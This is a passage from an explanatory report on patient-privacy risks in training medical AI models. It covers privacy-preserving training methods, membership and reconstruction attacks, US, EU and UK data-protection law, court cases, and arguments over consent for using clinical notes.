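Under strict privacy, protecting the pretraining patients lowered performance by about five more points, but the model still did much better than one pretrained on everyday photographs. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, roughly halved the remaining drop in performance on the two collections where the team tried it.

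Results on clinical text depend heavily on the task. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to identify 14 labels, such as pneumonia, from chest X-ray reports. The best F1 was 0.89 at ε = 10, compared with 0.90 for the same method without privacy and 0.96 for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. This task is easy because the report usually names the finding. Another program produced the labels, so the score measures agreement with that program. The paper's noise formula omits δ and the number of training steps. If the team used it as printed, the true ε was higher than 10.

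Assigning diagnosis codes to whole discharge summaries is harder. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on 44,778 MIMIC-III summaries to assign the 50 most common codes. F1 fell from 0.52 without privacy to 0.30 with private training at ε = 6. The best private result at that ε, 0.33, came from privately training two larger models, one to write synthetic notes and one to label them, and then training the small model on their output.

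Membership tests on all the private models had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51, which is about chance. The same test reached only 0.57 on the model trained without privacy protection, so the hospital would give up a lot of accuracy for a small measured reduction in leakage. But the attack was simple, and the mathematical guarantee would also protect any patients who are more exposed than the average suggests.

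### Who loses the most accuracy

Because clipping limits each person's influence, it could reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. The evidence from X-rays is mixed. In the 2024 German study, patients under 30 were the smallest age group, yet the model was most accurate for them at every ε. At ε = 0.29, AUROC fell by 5.2 points for patients under 30 and by 6.9 for those over 80. The authors suggest that young people's X-rays are easier to read. Accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses than for easy ones, regardless of the number of examples.

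In the 2026 study, patients aged 70 and over usually had the worst results. With the best starting point, strict privacy widened the gap between the best and worst age groups only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.4 points. The model that started from random parameters had the smallest gap under strict privacy, but only because it performed close to chance for every age group.

Mohammadi and colleagues found only five studies that compared patient groups, and only one of those looked at race. There is even less evidence on rare diseases. Dufour and Duncan excluded them by testing only the 50 most common codes, and even among those, the private models tended to do worse on the less frequent ones.

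### Federated learning

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes and sends out the updated model. This removes the need for a central database that a thief could copy, but the finished model can still memorise a patient's note as easily as if the hospitals had pooled their records.

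The updates can also reveal records, because the program calculates them from the records. One simple kind of network layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, called a bias. For a single record, the gradient for each weight is the error signal times the input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. If the inputs are 0.2 and 0.9 and the error signal is 0.5, the hospital sends 0.10, 0.45 and 0.5. Dividing the first two numbers by the third recovers the inputs exactly.

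When a batch contains many records, the update mixes them and this division no longer works. How realistic the threat is therefore depends on how much control the attacker has. Ziller and colleagues simulated a dishonest server that could choose the network's design and set the batch size to one. Without differential privacy, the server recovered nearly every image perfectly. With the normal batch size of 3,328 images, it recovered fewer than 5% of the images in the largest collection, even though it still controlled the design. A hospital that inspected the network would probably notice the tampering. Hospitals that know each other and check the code therefore face a fairly small risk, at least for images.

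A tiny amount of noise stopped this attack on the two smaller collections. At an ε of one billion, which gives no meaningful guarantee in theory, the server recovered none of their images, and the models were about as accurate as those trained without differential privacy. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. They also warn that better attacks could succeed where theirs failed, so a very large ε is better than no differential privacy but may not be enough protection.

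An earlier test on chest X-rays supports the same conclusion. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022), researchers tried to rebuild training images from a model that one participant had shared. When that participant had trained with ε = 10, the rebuilt images showed nothing recognisable, and a program could predict the patient's sex from them no better than chance.

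Neither study tested clinical notes, which may leak differently. In many language models, the table that turns tokens into numbers changes only in the rows for tokens in the training batch. A model update from a small clinic could therefore reveal that someone there takes a particular HIV drug, without revealing who.

### A teacher and a student

*Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* (Kehl, Jee and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to share a model without sharing anything trained directly on the hospital's patients. At the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, the team trained a "teacher" model on cancer doctors' notes to judge whether a patient had cancer, whether it was getting worse, and whether it was responding to treatment. The teacher then scored de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The team trained a "student"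 model to predict those scores from the same summaries, and sent only the student to another cancer centre, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. The student's AUROC was above 0.90 for all three judgements at both hospitals.

The hospital's own data was clearly useful. When the team used the general model Llama 3 as the teacher instead, the student's AUROC for identifying whether a patient had cancer was 0.48, no better than guessing.

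To test for leaks, the researchers deliberately overfitted a teacher model to 100 notes. A membership test distinguished those notes from others with an AUROC of 0.71 on the teacher and 0.55 on a student. The lower score doesn't show that the method works, because the student had failed to learn from the overfitted teacher and gave nearly the same output for every note, so it had nothing to leak. The test set also had only 80 notes, so the plausible range for the student's score is 0.43 to 0.66.

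The case for the method therefore rests mostly on reasoning. The student never sees the Dana-Farber notes and receives only three scores per document from them, which is far too little information to convey a sentence from a note. It could still pick up faint traces of whose records were in the teacher's data, and it could memorise the MIMIC summaries it was trained on. Kehl and colleagues expect a greater risk if the teacher produces text instead of scores, because the text could contain a patient's details.

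PATE, a stricter version of teacher-student training, adds a mathematical privacy guarantee. Several teacher models train on records from separate groups of patients and vote on each label, and the program adds noise to the vote counts. If all of one patient's records are in the same group, they can change only one teacher's vote.

### Removing duplicates

Deleting exact repeats before training leaves edited copies in place, so a program that cleans hospital notes would have to compare passages within each patient's file and delete near-copies too. Hospital notes contain so much pasted text that this would shrink the training data considerably. It might also remove context needed to understand later notes.

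Deduplication makes a model less likely to reproduce the line about the arrest, which appeared five times. It doesn't protect a striking detail that appears only once, and it doesn't stop membership tests. Unlike differential privacy, it gives no guarantee, so a hospital would have to test the model afterwards.

### Synthetic records

A hospital can train a generator on real records and release only the synthetic ones it produces. The original files stay private, but the generator can copy its training data, as the image generators did with scans. A synthetic note can also follow one real patient too closely. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) found that more than half the notes in a large part of MIMIC-IV contained a clinical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as medication, over 96% of notes had a unique combination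 of terms. Rewriting Anna's note around the same terms would therefore change the wording but keep the part that identifies her.

Training the generator with differential privacy limits leakage through synthetic notes, because anything produced from a private model's output keeps the same privacy guarantee. However, it also lowers the quality of the notes. In Dufour and Duncan's comparison, a model trained on privately generated notes had an F1 of about 0.22 at every ε from 2 to 6, so loosening the privacy limit within that range didn't help.

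### Restricting access

The simplest protection is to leave the model as it is and limit who can use it. A hospital can keep it on its own computers, require users to sign an agreement, hide the probabilities that membership tests rely on, and log or limit queries. These measures stop strangers from downloading the model and attacking it without limits. They matter most for text that takes many attempts to extract, such as the web documents that would have taken about 230,000.

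They do much less against people with permission to use the model. A clerk who isn't allowed to open Anna's file might still be able to ask the model about her, and the hospital's record system wouldn't log that as a visit to her chart. A limit on queries wouldn't help either, because Ronaghi and colleagues took only one output per prompt when they used appointment details to extract HIV diagnoses.

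## What the law permits

Most of the protections described so far are optional. No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom explicitly requires differential privacy or a membership test before a medical model is released. The law controls who may use a patient's record and for what purpose, but the three systems differ in approach. Protection under American law depends mostly on who holds the record, while under European law it depends on what the data reveals about a person.

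### Which data the law covers

HIPAA binds care providers that bill electronically, health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, and contractors that handle patients' information for any of them. Anna Keller's clinic must follow it, and so must a firm that summarises the clinic's notes. HIPAA applies whether a person or a program answers the clinic's phone, as Straight Arrow News' *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret* points out. But if Anna types the same facts into a general chatbot, HIPAA does not bind the company that runs it. Nor does it bind the bus depot if someone there learns that she has HIV.

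Some states have passed laws to close this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information held by almost any business, including what a program infers from nonmedical data, such as a likely pregnancy from shopping records. It excludes records that HIPAA already governs and does not protect people in their role as employees. Texas applies its medical privacy law to nearly anyone who comes into possession of protected health information.

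The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies to anyone who holds health data, except people acting in their private lives. The Court of Justice of the EU interprets "health data" broadly. In 2024 it held that customers' orders from a German pharmacy selling through Amazon were health data, even when the medicine needed no prescription, because an order can reveal something about a person's health. If Anna lived in Germany, the GDPR would apply to the chatbot company, the bus depot and anyone who used the line about her son's arrest. Her son would also have his own rights over that line.

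The GDPR is narrower than HIPAA in its treatment of the dead. It does not cover their data, though member states may protect it, whereas HIPAA protects a patient's information for 50 years after death. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, but British doctors also have a duty of confidence, older than the GDPR, that continues after a patient dies.

All three systems exempt data from these rules once nobody can identify the patient, but their standards differ. HIPAA's Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, while the GDPR requires that nobody could still identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Anna's de-identified note, which keeps the school bus and the arrest, could therefore fall outside HIPAA in Ohio but still be personal data in Germany.

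### Training without the patient's agreement

Under HIPAA, a hospital has three main ways to train a model on records without asking patients. The simplest is to treat the training as "health care operations", which a hospital may carry out with identifiable records. These operations include assessing and improving the quality of care, planning the business and creating de-identified data. A hospital that trains a model to forecast which of its own patients will return, or which claims insurers will deny, can plausibly argue that the work qualifies. A patient may ask to be left out, but the hospital can usually refuse.

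A contractor may train a model for the hospital on the same basis, but it generally may not use identifiable notes to build its own product for other customers. The contract can allow the contractor to de-identify the notes, and HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with them once they are de-identified.

If the main aim is to produce general knowledge, the work is research, and the hospital needs each patient's written permission or a waiver. An ethics board or a privacy board can grant a waiver if it finds that:

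- the use poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, with a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and a written promise not to reuse or pass on the data
- the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver
- they could not practicably do it without the identifiable information

A team that wants the notes of several million patients will easily meet the second condition, since nobody could contact them all. It will have more difficulty with the plan to destroy identifiers. Regulators wrote this condition with files in mind, which a hospital can delete. If a model has memorised a patient's name and diagnosis, deleting the notes does not remove them from the model. A board that took the memorisation evidence seriously would ask for the results of an extraction test before it called the risk minimal.

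The last way is to de-identify the records, which takes them out of HIPAA. A hospital may then sell them, and Straight Arrow News puts the trade in such data at more than $9 billion. HIPAA also lets hospitals share a "limited data set", which keeps dates and towns, for research, but only if the recipient signs a promise not to identify anyone. It requires no such promise for de-identified data, which has fewer details, so a buyer who re-identifies Anna from a Safe Harbor file does not break HIPAA unless HIPAA already binds that buyer.

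Under the GDPR, a hospital needs two legal grounds to use health data. Article 6 lists the grounds for using any personal data, including consent, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the organisation when the person's interests do not outweigh them. Article 9 bans the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies. The exceptions that matter most to a hospital are explicit consent, the provision and management of care, public health, and scientific research on a basis set out in EU or national law. A company's commercial interest may satisfy Article 6, but it is not one of the exceptions in Article 9.

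In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate it at the time, one sensitive item, such as a piece of health data, is enough to prohibit the use of the whole set unless an exception applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, cites this ruling in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The ruling is a problem for developers who scrape patients' forums, and hospitals cannot avoid the prohibition by arguing that their notes are mostly harmless text.

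The rules vary across the EU because the research exception depends on national law. A 2024 German law lets hospitals and practices use their own patients' records for research and quality assurance without consent if they pseudonymise the records, but it sharply limits passing them on. A hospital in another member state may need consent or a regulator's approval for the same project.

The EU is replacing part of this patchwork with the European Health Data Space, created by a 2025 regulation. Hospitals and many other holders of health data will have to supply it when a national body grants someone a permit. The permitted purposes include research, teaching, official statistics and, explicitly, training and testing algorithms, including AI systems and algorithms in medical devices. Both companies and universities can apply. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising, setting insurance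 terms, making decisions about job offers, or making other decisions that harm the people concerned.

Permit holders must work inside a secure computing environment, on data that is anonymised or, where they can justify it, pseudonymised. They must not try to identify anyone. They may take out only non-personal data, so a developer can take out a trained model only if it doesn't count as personal data.

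Patients will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to change their minds. Opting out doesn't affect existing permits, and a member state may let public bodies override it for some important purposes. The rules on this kind of secondary use start to apply in March 2029 for most data and in March 2031 for genetic data and some other types. The smallest practices are exempt unless their country decides otherwise.

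The United Kingdom is outside the Health Data Space. A British hospital must satisfy the UK version of the GDPR and the common law duty of confidence. Under that duty, a doctor may not share what a patient has told them in confidence unless the patient consents, the law requires it or an overriding public interest justifies it. Doctors can usually assume consent to share information for the patient's own care, but not for building a model.

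Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 provides the usual legal route for using confidential patient information in research without consent in England and Wales. The Health Research Authority can set aside the duty of confidence for a medical research project, on the advice of an independent panel called the Confidentiality Advisory Group. The applicant must show that neither consent nor anonymised data would be practicable. Approval lifts only the duty of confidence, so data protection law still applies.

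Patients in England can register a national data opt-out, which covers the use of confidential information for research and planning. It normally applies to projects with section 251 approval, but not to anonymised data. The courts have treated anonymised data as outside the duty of confidence since 1999, when the Court of Appeal allowed a company to collect prescription data, without patients' names, from pharmacists.

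| Way of training without asking | Who decides | Can the patient refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, health care operations | The hospital | May ask, but the hospital can usually refuse |
| HIPAA, research waiver | An ethics or privacy board | No general right |
| HIPAA, de-identified records | The hospital or its expert | No |
| GDPR, research exception | The hospital, within national law | Often, by objecting |
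| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | A national access body | Yes, with limited exceptions |
| England, section 251 | The Health Research Authority | Usually, through the national opt-out |

European law therefore relies less on consent than its reputation suggests. The biggest practical difference is that an outside body reviews many European projects in advance, while an American hospital that relies on the rules for health care operations or de-identification decides alone.

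### Whether a trained model is personal data

If a model's parameters are personal data, sharing the model means sharing patients' health data, which requires a legal ground. Otherwise, the developer can sell or publish the model without one.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they break text into fragments and keep only statistical relationships between them. On that view, a model can produce a fact about a person without containing a record of them. The opposing view is that the form of storage is irrelevant, since a compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either but still stores the data.

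The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request, rejects a general answer in either direction. It accepts that personal data can remain in a model's parameters in mathematical form, and it asks regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
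- that someone could obtain it from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is "insignificant". Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time, the available technology and the chance that the model will leak. A model designed to give out facts about the people it was trained on can never be anonymous. For other models, the required evidence depends on who has access, so a regulator can expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a hospital's staff can use.

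The opinion also lists what developers should be able to show, including measures against overfitting, differential privacy, tests for membership inference and for copied training text, and the ratio of training data to parameters. The list matches much of the research on leakage. The opinion warns that passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks tested. If a developer cannot document its case, the regulator may find a breach of the GDPR on that ground alone.

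Campaigners thought this left too much to the regulators. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights network EDRi warned that national authorities would apply their broad discretion inconsistently (Euronews, 2024). The opinion also restates the Article 9 ban on using health data but does not analyse how the ban applies to models, which is the issue that matters most for hospitals.

The Court of Justice added a complication in September 2025 with its ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken over Banco Popular. It invited comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the law firm William Fry, Deloitte received coded responses and had no access to the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own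 institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would get their comments. A lower court sided with the SRB, and the case then went to the Court of Justice.

The court held that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It may be anonymous to a recipient with no realistic way to identify people. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation that collects the data can identify them. The SRB could identify the people whose data it collected, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

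The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, apply this to a hospital that sends excerpts from patients' records, with nothing in them that identifies anyone, to an independent research institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute could find out who the patients are. Combined with the ruling, this means that the hospital must tell patients about the institute even if the institute's copy is anonymous. A contractor working on the hospital's instructions takes on the hospital's position, so an AI firm that trains a model for a hospital on coded notes is handling personal data even if it has never seen the key that links the codes to patients.

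The ruling's meaning is still disputed. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) calls the ruling controversial in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* and notes that the European Commission has proposed its own interpretation, which member state governments have rejected.

#### What the leakage evidence implies

The EDPB's test is demanding because it must be met "for any data subject". A model trained on 100,000 patients would fail if someone could extract the details of 100 of them, even though the other 99.9% were protected. Most studies report average results, which are weak evidence of anonymity because they can hide the few highly exposed patients that Knolle and colleagues found.

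The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained on family-practice notes would almost certainly not count as anonymous. An appointment reminder was enough to extract HIV diagnoses from it, and a relative or employer is reasonably likely to read such a reminder. The model that Stibbe and colleagues trained on coded records retained so little about individuals that there is a good case for calling it anonymous, although a regulator would want to see tests on the most exposed patients as well as on the whole group.

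By the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, an image generator that reproduces scans from its training data might be personal data for a hospital that holds another scan of the same patient, but anonymous for a stranger. The court was ruling on coded comments, though, so applying its reasoning to models is an extension.

Regulators will also have to decide how reliable an extracted fact must be. The opinion counts personal data that a model infers, even if it is inaccurate. The draft guidelines put more weight on accuracy, and their test is whether a technique gives an answer precise and reliable enough for someone to single a person out and treat them differently. Whether an extracted fact meets that test depends on which attacker the regulator has in mind, because an HIV diagnosis drawn from the family-practice model could be too unreliable for someone screening every patient, yet convincing to an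 employer who already suspected Anna and could treat her differently.

The EDPB draft cites a case in which the EU had published a press release, and the court judged identifiability from the position of investigative journalists because they were among the expected readers. A developer who publishes a medical model should likewise assume that some users will have the skill and motive to identify people in its training data.

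The British regulator's test is whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent and determined person who starts with no prior knowledge, could identify someone using public sources. The family-practice model revealed nothing to an attacker much like that, so a regulator who applied only this test would miss the danger from people who know the patient.

In the United States, HIPAA's rules do not mention trained models. They protect identifiable health information "in any form or medium", which could cover a model that recites Anna's note with her name in it. But if the hospital removed the 18 kinds of identifier before training, HIPAA covers neither the training text nor the model, even if the model repeats the line about the school bus and the arrest word for word. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a model's status depends on what someone can extract from it.

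California has adopted a view closer to Europe's. Since 2025, its general privacy law has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the law exempts patient information governed by HIPAA, so it applies more readily to chatbot companies than to hospitals.

#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, to settle some of these questions. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised data would no longer be personal data for an organisation without the means to identify people, and companies could rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI, subject to conditions. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a third change, a new exception in Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets.

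In the Commission's version of the exception, developers would first have to try to keep sensitive data out, and would have to remove what they find unless that would take disproportionate effort. This would help a company whose web scrape picks up some health information, but a hospital that deliberately trains on patients' notes would still need one of the existing exceptions.

In the agreed position they announced on 21 October 2026, EU member states refused to change the definition of personal data and added new rules on pseudonymisation (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states had the support of the EDPB and the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The position also keeps an exception for sensitive data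 in AI development, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

Neither side is happy with the result. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the agreed article on AI a "digital expropriation" because it would presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for data they entered decades ago. People could still object, but noyb points out that they already have that right. On the other side, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that a compromise text had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, and doubted that new exemptions would achieve much while the same regulators interpret them.

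Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Parliament was due to agree its own in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). That date looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The existing GDPR and the court's ruling remain the law until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

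### Who can complain, and what follows

A patient who thinks an American hospital has broken HIPAA can complain to the Office for Civil Rights in the US health department, which can impose fines. HIPAA also lets state attorneys general sue, but not individual patients. Some patients have sued under state law instead, for breach of confidence or negligence.

*Dinerstein v. Google* shows how hard it is to challenge training on health records in court. The University of Chicago Medical Center had given Google several years of patients' records to train software that predicts patients' medical needs. It removed names but left in treatment dates and any identifying details that its scrubbing had missed in the free-text notes. Their agreement forbade Google to identify anyone. Matt Dinerstein, a patient in 2015, sued both in 2019 on behalf of everyone whose records had gone to Google. He argued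 that Google could identify patients by combining the dates with the location data it collects from phones, and that the hospital had broken the promises in its own privacy notice.

The trial court dismissed the case in 2020. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the case did not belong in federal court, where a person can sue only over a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. Dinerstein had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to. The court rejected his arguments that a broken promise was an injury in itself and that he had paid for privacy he did not receive.

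The court did not decide whether the hospital had acted lawfully, because nobody could show the harm needed for a ruling on that question. A patient whose record was used to train a model would usually be in a weaker position than Dinerstein, who at least knew about the deal. Most patients never learn which models were trained on their records, and a membership test is weak evidence that any one person's record was used.

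State courts need not follow the federal rule on injury, and some state laws make suing easier. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act lets a patient claim $1,000 for a negligent release of medical information without proving any loss. However, California courts also require proof that someone unauthorised actually viewed the information. If a model leaked it, the patient would probably have to show that someone had prompted the model and read the answer. Washington's My Health My Data Act also allows private lawsuits, but the claimant must prove an injury to business or property, so an embarrassing disclosure may not qualify.

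The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers much of what HIPAA leaves out. It can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, such as sharing health data after promising not to, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires health apps to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. It has used both against apps, and in some settlements it has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. It doesn't need to prove that a broken promise harmed any particular user. But its powers mostly don't cover non-profits, which include many American hospitals.

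In the EU, anyone can complain to a national regulator free of charge. The regulator can order an organisation to stop using data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue for compensation, including for distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a person must show damage as well as a breach of the law, but that the damage need not be serious. Later that year it held that fear of misuse after a data breach can count as damage. Someone in Dinerstein's position could therefore bring a claim in the EU, although he would still need to persuade a judge that his fear was real and well founded.

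British law is closer to the American result for large groups. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a claim under the previous data protection law because it was brought on behalf of more than four million iPhone users without trying to show what each of them had suffered. Individuals can still claim for their own loss or distress, and the regulator can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover.

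The EDPB's opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the developer keeps using it, regulators must decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If a second organisation takes over the model, regulators should ask whether it properly checked how the developer obtained the data. A hospital buying a diagnostic model would be expected to check more thoroughly when the risk to patients is greater. If the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the original breach doesn't affect that use.

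This last rule gives developers a reason to remove personal data from their models. It could also reward a company that trains on patients' notes illegally and then removes the personal data from the model. The company would still be liable for the training, so the rule's effectiveness depends on regulators' willingness to punish illegal training.

### The case for and against the American rules

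Defenders of HIPAA can point out that its 18-item checklist is specific enough for a small clinic to follow without a lawyer. The same clinic would struggle to decide what means are "reasonably likely" to identify Anna, a question on which European courts and regulators disagree after eight years of the GDPR. The checklist also gives hospitals a reason to strip out names, because fewer would take the trouble if de-identified notes remained under the same restrictions as the originals.

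The record so far partly supports them, since few re-identifications of patients are known. Straight Arrow News reports that the NYU study of scrubbed notes found re-identification trivial, but the study's simulated attack rarely picked out the right patient. Europe has also moved somewhat closer to the American position, since the Health Data Space will let companies train algorithms on the records of patients who have not opted out.

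The critics' best argument is that the American rules fix a record's status on the day the hospital removes the identifiers, while the means of identifying people keep improving. *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (Klosek et al., Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes anonymisation as a temporary condition that AI erodes. It notes that the Justice Department has already stopped relying on anonymisation in one area. The department's 2025 rules treat moving Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China as a national security risk, and they generally still cover health records on more than 10,000 people after a company has removed the identifiers. Another part of the US government places no limits on selling the same de-identified records at home.

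Lavender Jiang, who led the NYU study, wants Congress to restrict the sale of such data. A smaller change would be to extend nationwide the ban on re-identifying patients that California and Texas already have. It would then be illegal for a buyer to match a Safe Harbor file to Anna, even though HIPAA allows it. The ban would do much less about models, because someone who asks a public chatbot about a bus driver in Harlow Falls isn't matching a file to a name, and may get the answer without trying to identify anybody.

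## Consent to the use of patients' records

The law often lets a hospital train a model on patients' notes without asking them, but the hospital can still choose to ask. It can involve patients in several ways, which differ mainly in how they treat people who never reply.

### Five ways to decide

Suppose the hospital in Harlow Falls, as invented as the town, wants to train a model on ten years of notes about 200,000 patients, including Anna Keller. The model would forecast who will return within 30 days. The hospital could use any of these:

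- Specific consent: the hospital describes this one project and uses only the notes of patients who agree to it.
- Broad consent: patients agree once to a range of future research under stated rules, such as an ethics board's review of each project.
- Dynamic consent: patients get an online account that lists each project, and they can change their answers at any time.
- Opt-out: the hospital announces the project and uses everyone's notes except those of patients who refuse.
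- Waiver: an ethics board allows the project without anyone asking the patients.

If half of 200,000 patients reply to a letter asking for consent, and 90% of those who reply agree, then 90,000 have consented, 10,000 have refused and 100,000 have not answered.

| Form | Notes the hospital can use | If Anna never replies | If the hospital later wants to forecast refused insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
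| Specific consent | 90,000 | Her notes stay out | It must ask again |
| Broad consent | 90,000 | Her notes stay out | It can go ahead if this fits the research patients agreed to |
| Dynamic consent | 90,000 at most | Her notes stay out | It lists the new project and patients choose |
| Opt-out | 190,000 | Her notes go in | It should announce the change and let people refuse |
| Waiver | 200,000 | Her notes go in | It needs a new decision from the board |

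The same 10,000 people refuse under every form of consent that gives them a choice, so the dispute over opt-out is about the 100,000 who did not reply. Some of them would have agreed but never opened the letter, and others would have objected if they had understood it. An opt-out respects patients' wishes only if patients know they can opt out.

Critics of broad consent say that nobody can make an informed decision about research that doesn't exist yet. Defenders answer that patients are agreeing to how decisions will be made, much as they trust a surgeon to handle whatever turns up during an operation. Dynamic consent gives patients the most control, but people who are very ill or rarely go online are less likely to use it.

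Under any of these forms, the hospital can drop Anna's notes from the next training run but not from a model that already exists.

### The argument for training without asking

The argument has four premises:

1. Patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients' records, so they should help future patients in the same way.
2. Using one more record costs that patient very little.
3. A hospital can't practicably ask everyone.
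4. Patients who agree differ from those who don't, so a model trained only on willing patients would work less well for the rest.

Ruth Faden and colleagues defended a duty like the one in the first premise in 2013, arguing that patients should contribute to improving the care they rely on. An old objection is that receiving a benefit doesn't create a debt. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns running a public address system for everyone's entertainment. He argued that someone who has enjoyed listening doesn't owe them a day's work. But Anna, unlike the listener, went to her doctor and asked for treatment that relies on other people's records. Her duty covers only uses that benefit patients, however. It may cover a forecast of who will return to hospital, which could help later patients, but a forecast of refused insurance claims mostly helps the hospital's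 finances.

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Barbara Sahakian argued in 2016 that sharing health data is like an easy rescue, where someone can do a lot of good at little risk. The risk is small for most patients, but Ronaghi and colleagues extracted HIV diagnoses from a model using only the details in an appointment reminder. A hospital can reduce that risk a great deal by removing identifying details from the notes, testing the model and keeping it on its own computers. So the premise that sharing carries little risk is true of only some projects. Security measures also don't resolve the complaint of people who feel wronged when someone uses what they said in confidence without asking, even if nothing leaks.

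Asking every patient for consent is hard, because over ten years patients move, change their names and die. A hospital that sends appointment reminders could also send a notice, but far fewer people would answer it than receive it. A Canadian stroke registry employed nurses to ask for consent. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that it enrolled 39% of eligible patients in its first phase and 51% in its second, and that seeking consent cost about C$500,000 over two years. These results are a strong reason not to require every patient's consent, but the hospital should still tell patients about the project, since letting them opt out requires only an announcement.

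The same registry is a well-known example of consent bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't, largely because the sickest patients were the hardest to ask. A model trained on the enrolled patients would badly underestimate the risk of dying from a stroke. Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in 2009 and found that people who agreed often differed from those who didn't in age, sex, race, income or health, but the size and direction of the differences varied between studies. A hospital therefore can't know in advance which way its model will be wrong, which makes the bias harder to correct.

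An opt-out makes the bias much smaller. If 5% of patients opt out and 20% of them die, compared with 10% of those who stay, the true death rate is 10.5% and the model learns a rate of 10%. But refusals may be concentrated in particular groups. If 40% of patients with HIV opted out, the model would have much less data on HIV, and its forecasts would probably get worse for the patients with HIV who stayed in.

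Together, the premises support including patients who never reply, provided the project benefits patients and the hospital controls the risk, but they don't support training in secret.

### The argument against

Opponents start from the patient's side of the exchange:

1. Patients gave the information in order to get care.
2. They could not have foreseen that anyone would train a model on it.
3. Companies may take most of the gains.
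4. Patients with rare or stigmatised conditions face more of the risk.

Anna told Dr Osei about her son's arrest to explain why she wasn't sleeping. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, sending that information elsewhere needs a justification. But hospitals have long used notes to check the quality of care and to teach students, and few patients seem to mind. Those uses keep the information among people with a duty of confidence. Training a model that stays inside the hospital is fairly similar, but releasing one that anyone can download is not, because it could expose the information to people without that duty.

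Patients who described their symptoms in 2016 did not foresee that a language model might be trained on their records. If that were enough to forbid the training, it would also have blocked the study of Kaiser Permanente's records that estimated the harm done by Vioxx, since those patients couldn't have foreseen that study either. But the hospital can foresee the training now and tell living patients before it starts. The patients' lack of foresight is therefore a good argument for giving notice, but a weaker one for leaving out the records of people who have died, which the hospital may need most if it wants to predict deaths.

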